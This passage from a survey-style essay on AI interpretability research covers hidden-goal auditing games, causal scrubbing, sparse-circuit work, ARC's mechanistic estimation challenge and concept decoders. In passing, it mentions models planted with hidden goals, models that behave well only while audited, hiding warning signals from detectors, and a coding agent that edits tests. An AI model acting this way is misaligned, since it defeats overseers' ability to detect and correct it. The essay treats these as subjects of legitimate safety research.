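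- **Planting.** The red team uses several methods, including changes to the original training data and imitation of another model. It checks that each behaviour really occurs, and it plants more than one goal in some models.
- **Scoring.** Auditors give a probability that each model has a hidden goal and name a limited number of goals. The main result is the share of planted goals they find while accusing no more than 5% of the innocent models.

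Access needs the most care, because it determines what a win means. Auditors of equal skill, with equal time and computing power, should work under four conditions:

| | Without training data | With training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs and outputs only** | The black-box baseline | Shows what searching the data adds |
| **Weights and activations too** | Shows what interpretability adds | Shows whether interpretability adds anything to search |

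In the left-hand column, nobody may train an interpretability tool on the planted documents. Auditors should also have no untouched copy of the model to compare with, because Szablewski and colleagues got their best results from such comparisons and developers often have no suitable copy. Some games do supply one. In Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues' *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), the blue team must pick the compromised model from two similar ones.

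Black-box auditors also need realistic materials, because a model that recognises an audit may behave well until the audit ends. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) supplied an auditing agent with system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments, and a measure of how realistic its audits looked rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

Agents could audit so many models, which would be too many for human teams. AuditBench already involved 11,648 audits, with 13 set-ups each run 16 times on each of 56 models.

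## Complete reverse-engineering and the search for simpler circuits

An auditor who finds one hidden goal in a model still can't tell whether there is another. A complete account of the model's computation would show whether there is. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the aim of producing one in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, after Google DeepMind's team had turned away from it. He said he was giving his own view, not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team.

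### Why aim for a full explanation

Gao's first reason is that knowing the mechanism can separate hypotheses that predict the same behaviour. He compares two ways of finding a fault in a program. A programmer can add print statements, which yield a few facts per run and sometimes give a misleading picture. A debugger shows the program's state directly, so the programmer may notice several wrong assumptions at once. Black-box experiments on a model are like print statements. For example, after several such experiments, the investigators of Kimi's shortcuts still couldn't rule out that the model had recognised the test.

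His second reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers need knowledge that will still apply to it. A developer who understands why an alignment technique works, rather than having just found it by trial and error, can judge which changes to a model would break it.

Google DeepMind's team is less worried about this. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* predicts that if AGI arrives soon, the first truly dangerous systems will be fairly similar to today's language models, and adds that much interpretability work doesn't transfer well anyway. Gao's argument depends on some of it transferring. He hopes researchers will find motifs that recur inside models, which is close to the claim that they recur across different networks. Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence for that claim in 2020.

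### Two measures of success

Gao also disputes that such an ambitious aim leaves researchers without feedback. Full understanding has no precise definition, but neither does AGI, and developers have still made rapid progress by improving scores. He proposes two kinds of score.

The first tests the description of a feature, in four steps:

1. A researcher writes down when the feature is active, for instance "on text that follows a single quotation mark".
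2. Someone who sees only this description, typically a language model, predicts the feature's activations on new text.
3. The researcher overwrites the real activations with the predicted ones.
4. The rest of the network runs as usual, and the researcher measures how much worse it performs.

Suppose the network's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, is 3.0. It rises to 3.4 if the researcher sets the feature to zero, and to 3.1 if the researcher replaces the feature's activations with those predicted from the description. The description then recovers (3.4 − 3.1)/(3.4 − 3.0), or 75%, of what the feature contributed.

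The second score measures a circuit's faithfulness. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and checks whether the behaviour survives, then ablates the circuit and checks whether the behaviour disappears. The outcome depends heavily on what replaces the ablated activations. For example, a network might close a string of text with a double quotation mark if *a* + *b* is positive and a single one if it is negative. The values of *a* and *b* are 1 and 1.5 when the string opened with a double mark, and −1 and −1.5 when it opened with a single mark. A researcher claims that *a* is the whole circuit and that *b* doesn't matter.

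If the two kinds of string are equally common, the average of *b* is 0. Replacing *b* with its average leaves only *a*, and the network is always right, so the false claim passes the test. Replacing *b* with its value on a randomly chosen input makes the network wrong half the time, because −1.5 outweighs 1. The reverse test also exposes the mistake, since the network still gives the right answer without *a*.

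### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced a stricter test based on random replacement, *Causal Scrubbing*. Researchers must state a hypothesis precisely enough to imply which activations are interchangeable, and then swap those activations.

One of its examples is a network that receives three numbers and has to report whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines their results, and C is irrelevant. If the hypothesis is right, a researcher running the network on (5, 6, 7) can replace A's activation with the one it had on (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3. B's activation can come from any input whose second number is greater than 3, and C's from any input at all.

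The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, making every permitted replacement at once with randomly chosen inputs. It repeats this many times and averages the loss. Redwood Research converted the result into a percentage for one of its test models:

score = (loss with shuffled answers − loss after scrubbing) / (loss with shuffled answers − loss of the intact model)

A perfect hypothesis scores 100%, and one that preserves nothing useful scores about 0%. The model was a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that checked whether sequences of brackets balanced. The researchers made three claims about its mechanism. One pair of claims scored 88% and another scored 84%, but all three together scored 72%, because a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements and so has more ways to fail.

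They also tested a popular account of induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier predicts B when A appears again. The simple version scored 35%. The score rose to 86% after the researchers let information flow along more paths, for example by letting the model compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

A high score doesn't prove a hypothesis. If two features always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a component detects. It can also score an explanation too highly if the explanation omits a part of the network that suppresses the described mechanism. Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. A few months later, one of the method's developers wrote that they didn't know whether such explanations were nearly good enough for alignment or too incomplete to be useful. Buck Shlegeris, another co-author, thinks the work's main contribution was its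 negative results about interpretability, which he says led the group to abandon the subject within months. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size.

Gao says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures researchers can devise. He doesn't specify the measures, but he can't mean causal scrubbing on tiny models, where scores were well above zero. A plausible reason for zeros on larger models is that errors compound. If each of 100 explanations preserves 95% of what matters and these fractions multiply, all 100 together preserve 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

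Researchers therefore use weaker measures and try to tighten them over time. Gao and Shlegeris both describe how this creates an incentive problem, because a stricter test makes a circuit look worse and so few people want to publish with one. Gao proposes that the field give researchers more credit for rigour.

### From two dozen heads to a few channels

As evidence of progress, he compares two circuits. A transformer consists mainly of attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones, and neurons, which process each position separately. A head carries its information in channels that each hold a single number.

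In 2022 researchers published a circuit for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Given "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", the model should continue with "Anna". The circuit contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total, and the researchers did not try to explain the neurons. Such circuits can also include unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied statistical tests to published circuits and found two that could lose 20% of their connections with little effect.

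In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the network itself simpler. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels, which made it harder for the model to spread one concept over many of them.

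The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They replaced each activation outside the circuit with its average value. A circuit passed if its loss was at most 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting a sparse circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

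The clearest circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal, which determines which kind of mark closes the string.

| | Indirect objects (2022) | Closing strings (2025) |
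|---|---|---|
| **Model** | GPT-2, trained in the ordinary way | A transformer trained with nearly all its weights at zero |
| **Attention** | Over two dozen whole heads | Two channels of one head |
| **Neurons** | Not explained | Two |
| **Replacement for other parts** | Averages over the task's own prompts | Averages over the training data |

The last row favours the newer circuit, because an average over the task's prompts still contains whatever those prompts share, such as the need to name a person next. But the comparison is uneven because of the difference in the first row. Researchers had to study GPT-2 as it was, whereas OpenAI trained the sparse models to have simple circuits. Gao concedes this and guesses that the approach will extend to existing models.

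The team also explained circuits by hand for only three tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about one researcher-day. The circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. Activations that should mean the same thing are interchangeable on some tasks but not others, and the circuits performed much worse when supposedly irrelevant parts were replaced at random than when they were replaced with averages. Gao and colleagues argue that using averages is unlikely to make a circuit look much better than it is, especially since deleting the circuit destroys the behaviour.

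Their most convincing result is a prediction that the model will write too few closing brackets when a nested list is long. Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. In a simplified version, the signal is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average is above 0.15. A nested list with 2 open brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, so the model correctly writes two. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model writes only one.

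The real model failed on long lists in this way. The researchers could also make it wrongly write two brackets after a simple list by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the circuit had revealed something about models not trained to be interpretable. However, the researchers' simplified account of the circuit left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons.

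A circuit explains one task, but a complete explanation of a model would have to cover every weight on every task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero ones could be explained individually. The same was not true of weights in dense models.

### The cost of sparsity and an interpretable GPT-1

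Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Better engineering could narrow the gap but not close it, because modern chips get their speed from multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. Gao and colleagues conclude that their method will not produce an interpretable frontier model. They also found it hard to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability.

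The researchers propose two ways to learn about larger models anyway. One is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small networks called bridges that translate activations between them at each layer. In an early test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark where a double one belonged. A similar experiment on colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. The other proposal is to train a bridged model that covers only a narrow topic, such as deception or refusal, which might take a manageable amount of compute even for a large dense model.

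The other proposal is to build a series of sparse models, perhaps up to the capability of GPT-3, and look for motifs that also occur in frontier systems. Gao's milestone for this proposal is an interpretable GPT-1, meaning a model that people can fully understand and that is about as capable as OpenAI's first GPT, from 2018. He expects that researchers would learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2 by studying it.

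The milestone is modest by 2026 standards but still distant. Neurons and connections picked at random from the sparse models are generally much harder to understand than those in the chosen circuits, and the Alignment Research Center has published networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters as unsolved puzzles. Reaching the milestone would also leave transfer to frontier models unproven, because larger models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

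### Attribution graphs and parameter decomposition

Anthropic's attribution graphs start from an existing model. Researchers train transcoders to replace the model's neurons, then calculate how much each active feature adds to later features and to the output on a particular prompt. If one feature adds 3 to a later feature and another subtracts 1, the graph shows an arrow for each, and together they contribute 2 to the later feature's strength. This method has produced circuits for many behaviours of production models, including the planned rhyme described earlier.

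Gao considers circuit tracing another route to full understanding, one that gives up some rigour to reach frontier models. Its attribution graphs show what an attention head carried from one word to another but do not fully explain why the head attended to the first word, although Anthropic has made progress on this. Each graph describes only one prompt, because the general connections between features are too noisy to read directly. The graphs also depend on transcoders, which only approximate the model.

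Parameter decomposition works on the weights themselves. In 2026 it reached a complete, if small, language model, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took apart with a method called VPD. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD writes each table of weights *W* as a sum of simple pieces:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures the incoming activation along one direction, *v*, and writes the result along another, *u*. If *v* = (0.8, −0.6) and the activation is (3, 4), the result is 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0, so a researcher can remove the piece on that input without changing the output. Training looks for pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input.

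The pieces that don't matter should also be removable in any combination. An earlier version of the method checked random combinations, which can easily miss a harmful one. With 20 unimportant pieces there are about a million combinations, so if exactly one combination broke the model, 100 random checks would have about a 0.01% chance of finding it. VPD instead searches for the removals that do the most damage and trains the pieces to withstand them. Like causal scrubbing, it addresses the worry that an explanation may pass only because the test was too weak.

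Bushnaq and colleagues report that the pieces are about as easy to interpret as the features of transcoders and offer a better balance between simplicity and accuracy under standard training. Many pieces in the attention layers extend over several heads. Two of these pieces together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". If pieces commonly extend over several heads, a list of whole heads, like the 2022 circuit, divides the network in the wrong places. The researchers also drew attribution graphs between the pieces and used what they learned to edit by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions. The edit had predictable effects, which is good evidence that the pieces are real. Whether the method works on a model thousands of times larger is an open question.

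### Too much detail, and networks that repair themselves

A commenter on Gao's post argued that full understanding is unattainable because an AI system absorbs more detail from the world than any person could hold in mind. In the commenter's view, looking up only the detail relevant to one question doesn't avoid the problem, because a perfect answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. The commenter saw little reason to call the goal ambitious if it is only to get more reliable answers than other methods give, but still liked most of the research and wanted it to continue.

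This is a strong objection to completeness but a weaker one to Gao's programme, whose progress he measures by rising scores. Understanding can also be useful before it is complete, as the failure on long lists showed. Another reader asked whether researchers might end up with a valid explanation for each small region of the data but none for the whole. Attribution graphs are already close to this. An auditor could use them to explain any past failure, but not to rule out a failure on a new kind of input.

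Self-repair is a more practical difficulty. When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts may compensate by changing their output. Suppose one head adds 4 points to the score of the right answer and a later head adds 1. When the first head is removed, the later head adds 4 instead. The total falls only from 5 to 4, so the first head appears to contribute only 1 point. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists self-repair among its reasons for thinking that near-complete reverse-engineering is far out of reach, because it keeps interventions from giving clean results. The commenter added that some heads lower the right answer's score, which complicates matters further.

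Results from the sparse models partly answer this objection. Deleting a circuit ruined performance, so the rest of the model did not compensate for the loss on those tasks. But the tasks were simple, and the training discouraged the kind of redundancy that makes dense models hard to study.

Nanda's team also sees no sign that inherently interpretable models will become efficient enough for frontier use. Gao and colleagues largely agree, so the dispute is about how much to invest in smaller interpretable models. In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda was willing to accept much less than a full account of a model. The episode's summary suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, provided other techniques fill the gaps. That would still miss about 19% of them, which might include a scheming model's plan.

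One reader defended Gao by arguing that methods which find a warning signal and optimise against it will work only for a limited time, since models may learn to hide the signal. The reader wanted to judge ambitious work by where it could lead after ten years of effort and a great deal of AI labour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* favours judging it by its results on practical tasks, like any other approach, and accepts even a very complicated method if it does well. The bracket circuit already meets part of that standard, because researchers used it to predict a failure and then found that failure in ordinary models. Nobody has yet used a circuit of this kind to predict a safety failure in a frontier model.

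## The Alignment Research Center: predicting a network's behaviour from its weights

Gao and colleagues test an explanation by ablating parts of a network and checking whether a behaviour remains. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants an explanation to give a numerical estimate instead. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, explaining a model trained to score well on a task means producing a mechanistic estimate of its score.

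An estimate is mechanistic if it follows deductively from the network's weights and structure. The usual alternative, sampling, runs the network on random inputs and assumes that other inputs would give similar results. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how strict the distinction is. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate corrects only for those 100 outputs, because nothing in the network's structure implies that the other outputs are also 1. If there are a million possible inputs, the mechanistic estimate is 0.0001. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it applies the term consistently enough to guide its research.

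ARC's practical interest is in rare catastrophes. Suppose developers have a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or safe, and the label "catastrophic" requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate their probabilities separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results. Developers would still have to build the detector, and a more capable model might fool it.

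### Matching random sampling

ARC's main measure of an estimate is its squared error for a given amount of computation, with sampling as the baseline. The largest AlgZoo model that ARC has studied in depth has 432 parameters and is right on 95.3% of inputs. If a researcher estimates that accuracy from 1,000 random inputs, the standard error is

√(0.953 × 0.047 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0067

or 0.67 percentage points. Halving the error takes four times as many inputs. One run of this model needs just under 3,000 multiplications, so 1,000 runs need about 3 million. A mechanistic method matches sampling here if it can use the same 3 million multiplications and typically come within 0.67 points. It must do so on average over many versions of the model, because anyone who simply guessed 95% would be closer than that on this one.

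ARC conjectures that this is always possible, and calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. It says that every network architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation about as short as the weights themselves, such that the estimator, given the explanation, satisfies two conditions for any tolerance ε:

time ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × time for one run of the network

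squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the network's output

Sampling with 1/ε² inputs achieves the same error in about the same time. The estimator must also be mechanistic.

The principle as stated so far has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input, called the context, and requiring good estimates on average over random contexts. The explanation then has to help with many contexts, and it is too short to list the answer for each one.

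The argument for the conjecture is that a large deviation from what a simple analysis predicts must have a cause. Suppose the analysis predicts that a network with 100 binary inputs will output 1 half the time, but it does so only 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the network depends on only 10 of its inputs, an explanation can include this fact, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those inputs. ARC expects mechanistic methods to beat sampling by a wide margin on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones, but it claims only that they match sampling in general.

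An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, "train and explain", in which an algorithm monitors training and builds the explanation, using roughly as much computation as training does. If it used exactly as much, a developer would pay twice as much for a model, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

### A model with 10 parameters

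AlgZoo contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. One family has to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest model that ARC analyses from this family reads only two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, so it has to pick the smaller. It reads them one at a time and stores what it needs in two neurons, *h*:

*h* = ReLU(*Ux*₀) after the first number

*h*′ = ReLU(*Wh* + *Ux*₁) after the second

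scores = *Vh*′

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. *U* contains two weights, and *W* and *V* contain four each. The model chooses the position with the higher score.

ARC also built a version by hand that never makes a mistake. One of its neurons adds each new number and the other subtracts it. At the second step, each neuron also subtracts its own old value and adds the other's. On the inputs 3 and 1, the neurons hold (3, 0) after the first number. The second step gives −3 + 0 + 1 = −2 and 3 − 0 − 1 = 2, which ReLU turns into (0, 2). The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, which is −2. The score for the second position is the reverse, 2, so the model correctly picks the second number. Whatever the inputs, the neurons end up holding *x*₁ − *x*₀ and *x*₀ − *x*₁, with the negative one set to zero.

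The trained model has the same pattern of signs but less tidy weights. The score for its second position minus the score for its first is

Δ = *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁

where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive. The model is right if Δ is positive whenever *x*₀ is larger and negative whenever *x*₁ is larger. The two coefficients change when a neuron switches on or off, which divides the possible inputs into six regions. In four of them, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to prove that the model is always right.

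Mistakes occur only in the other two regions, where the coefficients should be equal but differ by about 1 part in 2,048. On a graph of the two inputs, the line at which the model changes its answer is therefore tilted by about 1/4,096 of a radian from the correct line. The two regions together contribute an error of 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle. The inputs come from a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), which favours no direction, so the error rate is

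(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the rate ARC measured. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

ARC uses a second measure, surprise accounting, to judge whether an explanation is complete. A check with two equally likely outcomes adds 1 bit to the total surprise, and a coincidence with a 1 in 2¹¹ chance adds 11. Any surprise about the model's accuracy that remains after the explanation is also added, but here almost none remains.

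| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 weights in *W* is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of two regions | 22 |
| **Total** | **40** |

ARC counts a model as fully understood if this total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the weights. It considers 40 bits plausible, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. But ARC does not calculate how many bits training used, so the verdict is partly a judgement. The most it could have used is 320 bits, if each of the 10 weights takes up 32.

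### Why 432 parameters are too many

The next model takes three numbers as input, has 32 parameters and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region would already take too much computation, so ARC used approximate symmetries to check several at once. The resulting estimates were about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands this model fully, though it is less sure than it is about the smaller one. ARC also used the analysis to build an improved version by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time.

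The 432-parameter model reads ten numbers and has 16 neurons. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so ARC looked for features instead, as other interpretability researchers often do. It found two neurons whose sum is always the largest number so far. At each step, the first becomes the sum of both, and the second becomes the new number minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. On the inputs 5, 9 and 2, the pair goes from (0, 5) to (5, 4) to (9, 0), with sums of 5, 9 and 9.

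Three more neurons combine with these to compute similar quantities, including the maximum when one of the earlier numbers is left out. This is useful because the maximum of this list without the 9 is 5, the second-largest number. ARC used the idea to build a model by hand that leaves out each of the ten numbers in turn. It is right 99% of the time but needs 22 neurons.

This falls well short of ARC's standard, though many researchers would count it as good progress on the circuit. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained model's neurons to those of the handmade one. The descriptions of the five neurons are approximate, and the errors grow as the neurons become more complicated. ARC could not turn its partial understanding into an adequate estimate of the model's accuracy, and says that matching sampling on this model would be a major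 research breakthrough.

ARC has set the task as an open challenge, and no one appears to have met it. When ARC announced a separate contest in May 2026, it still described good estimation for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models", and chose random networks instead.

### Estimating wide random networks

ARC has made more progress on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. Each layer of an MLP multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a function such as ReLU. The estimator uses a particular network's weights to estimate that network's average output over Gaussian inputs.

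The first layer shows how this can work without running the network. Suppose a neuron computes 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂, where the inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The result is Gaussian with variance 9 + 16 = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. The average after ReLU is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. An estimate from 1,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.09.

Later layers are harder because ReLU's outputs aren't Gaussian. Wu and colleagues describe the distribution at each layer by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution is from Gaussian. Their method, cumulant propagation, approximates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes the general approach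 as alternating between an exact step of the computation and a simplification that keeps the description from growing too large.

Simplification adds little error in a wide network, because each neuron sums so many small contributions that the total is nearly Gaussian. If the method tracks cumulants up to order *K* in a network of width *n*, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*nᴷ*. This required special treatment for cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, because these are much larger than the rest. Without that and another correction, making the network wider did not reduce the error.

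For a fixed depth and a small enough error, Wu and colleagues proved that their best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but their experiments used ReLU and gave similar results. At width 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants began to do worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the methods are often slower than sampling, though ARC has made no serious attempt to optimise them.

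The results on rare events are closer to ARC's purpose. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output neuron's input exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. Their relative error was under 30% for probabilities of around 1 in 570,000. A set of 5,695 random samples would include such an event only about one time in a hundred, and would otherwise give an estimate of zero.

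They also used the estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, by reducing a calculated error instead of one measured on samples. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees apply only to random weights.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would update the estimate after each step of training. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the current method ignores them. ARC hopes that some form of advice, also updated during training, could specify which ones the estimator should track, but it has no working algorithm for this.

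### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC and the competition company AIcrowd turned the random-network problem into a public contest in 2026. Entrants submit a program that receives a network's weights and predicts the average activation of each neuron in the final layer. They may use any method, including sampling, and any amount of help from language models. The score, where lower is better, is the squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, or by 0.1 if the share is smaller than that. In both main phases, the budget was enough for about 65,000 random samples.

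AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) offered $50,000 in prizes for that phase, and the second phase added $100,000. The shape of the network changed each time:

| Round | Width | Layers | Depth ÷ width | What worked best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Cumulant propagation with learned corrections |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Variations of sampling |
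| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | Cumulant propagation, well ahead of sampling |

The fourth column accounts for much of the pattern. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of their method is at most proportional to (depth/width)ᴷ. With third-order cumulants (K = 3), raising the ratio from 1/64 to 1/8 could therefore multiply the squared error by up to 8³, or 512.

*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of published entries, reports that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32. One entrant traced part of the decline to errors in the estimated mean, which pass from layer to layer without shrinking and so accumulate across all 32 layers.

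The successful sampling methods also used some knowledge of the network. Because the networks add no constants, doubling an input doubles the output, so entrants could handle the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) used a fixed set of evenly spread directions and scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. Team Puffi, in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, combined such a set with an analytic correction and scored about 7 times better. In an update to the census, jamesrahenry (2026) attributes a 17.6% reduction in Team Puffi's error to the correction.

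ARC had said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. Phase 1 showed that current mechanistic methods lose to sampling on deep, narrow networks. This doesn't refute ARC's expectation, since someone may still find a better mechanistic method. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) states that the organisers changed the networks' shape to make cumulant-based methods more competitive. Success in Phase 2 is therefore weak evidence that anyone has solved the problem of depth.

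The improvement over sampling was still large. In *Everything we tried*, the one-person team 504aldo reported in September that its version of cumulant propagation scored about 200 times better than sampling. The team was then around tenth on the public leaderboard, where lower scores are better, and the leaders' scores were roughly half its own. Submissions closed on 17 October, and a participant said the winners would be announced on 15 November. The final ranking uses new networks, so it may differ from the public one.

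### What a score leaves out

A clear score lets many people, and language models, work on the problem without first agreeing on what understanding means, but it also rewards work that adds little understanding. After 504aldo's accuracy stopped improving, the team halved its score by halving the computation, partly with a well-known way of multiplying matrices in fewer operations. In Phase 1, two entries at the top of the leaderboard had errors lower than any published technique could explain. According to jamesrahenry, both entries disappeared in the final rescoring and nobody explained how they had worked. AIcrowd then tightened the rules so that entrants had to do all their computation through its operation counter.

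ARC addresses part of this with a separate, discretionary prize for algorithms. In *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC says it is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque code written by language models. That preference is reasonable, but it means ARC still relies on human judgement about whether a low error reflects the kind of progress it wants.

One of 504aldo's improvements shows why this is difficult. The team replaced a compute-heavy calculation of fourth-order cumulants with the covariances multiplied by one fitted number per layer, and nearly halved the error. The replacement is part of a mechanistic method and its benefit is easy to measure, but the team says it is an open question why it works. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote all of the team's code.

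ARC does not require people to understand its explanations. It expects that the explanation of a large network could be as big as the network and just as incomprehensible, and that an algorithm would process it instead of a person. This avoids the objection that no one could hold a complete account of a model in mind, but it limits which questions the explanation can answer. In the earlier case of a coding agent that edits tests, an estimator could predict how often the agent will do so, given a reliable detector for it. An engineer who wants to know why the agent edits tests would need another method. ARC says its approach is "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

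ARC's methods are still far from working on language models. A model with 4 billion parameters is about ten million times bigger than the network that ARC cannot yet explain. ARC's estimators also need a mathematical description of the inputs, such as a Gaussian distribution, and nobody has one for the text people send to a chatbot. Wu and colleagues list inputs known only through examples as an open problem, along with trained networks and very deep random networks.

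Language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so ARC argues that fully understanding AlgZoo's models is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models. But some uses may not require full understanding. A method that gave even a rough probability for a rare failure in a trained network would give developers information that sampling could not. ARC has demonstrated such a method only on random networks, which have no learned failures.

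## Training models to put activations into words

ARC expects an algorithm, not a person, to read the explanation of a large network. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, an essay from December 2025, also proposes having a machine do the understanding, but one that people can question. The essay responds to Google DeepMind's pragmatic agenda and Gao's defence of complete reverse-engineering. Its author agrees with the pragmatic researchers about testing ideas on real behaviour, but thinks they pay too little attention to how networks build complex computations out of simpler ones. Complete reverse-engineering addresses this, but the author considers it very indirect and potentially impossible.

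The essay proposes training an AI assistant to do interpretability. Researchers would pick a task that the assistant could do well only by learning something important about a network's internals, such as predicting the result of an intervention or finding the neurons that switch a behaviour off. They would train it on a lot of data and design it so that people could access what it had learned. Explanations would then improve with more data and computing power, as language models do.

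In the author's view, people would ask the assistant only questions whose answers they could often test. The author also hopes that, in the limit, the assistant would understand the network completely. But a system that predicts a model's next words from its activations may only be working out what text the model has read, which requires no knowledge of how the model processes that text. How well the assistant understands the network therefore depends heavily on the training task.

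### Predictive concept decoders

The essay's main example is *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), from the research group Transluce. *Predictive Concept Decoders* trains an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 directions, or concepts, and reduces the activation at each token to the 16 strongest. The decoder, a lightly adapted copy of the model under study, receives only these concepts and a question about the model. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

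The encoder and decoder first train together on ordinary web text, which needs no labelling. The model under study, Llama 3.1 8B, reads 32 tokens, the encoder compresses its activations on the last 16, and the decoder learns to predict the 16 tokens that follow. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about its user.

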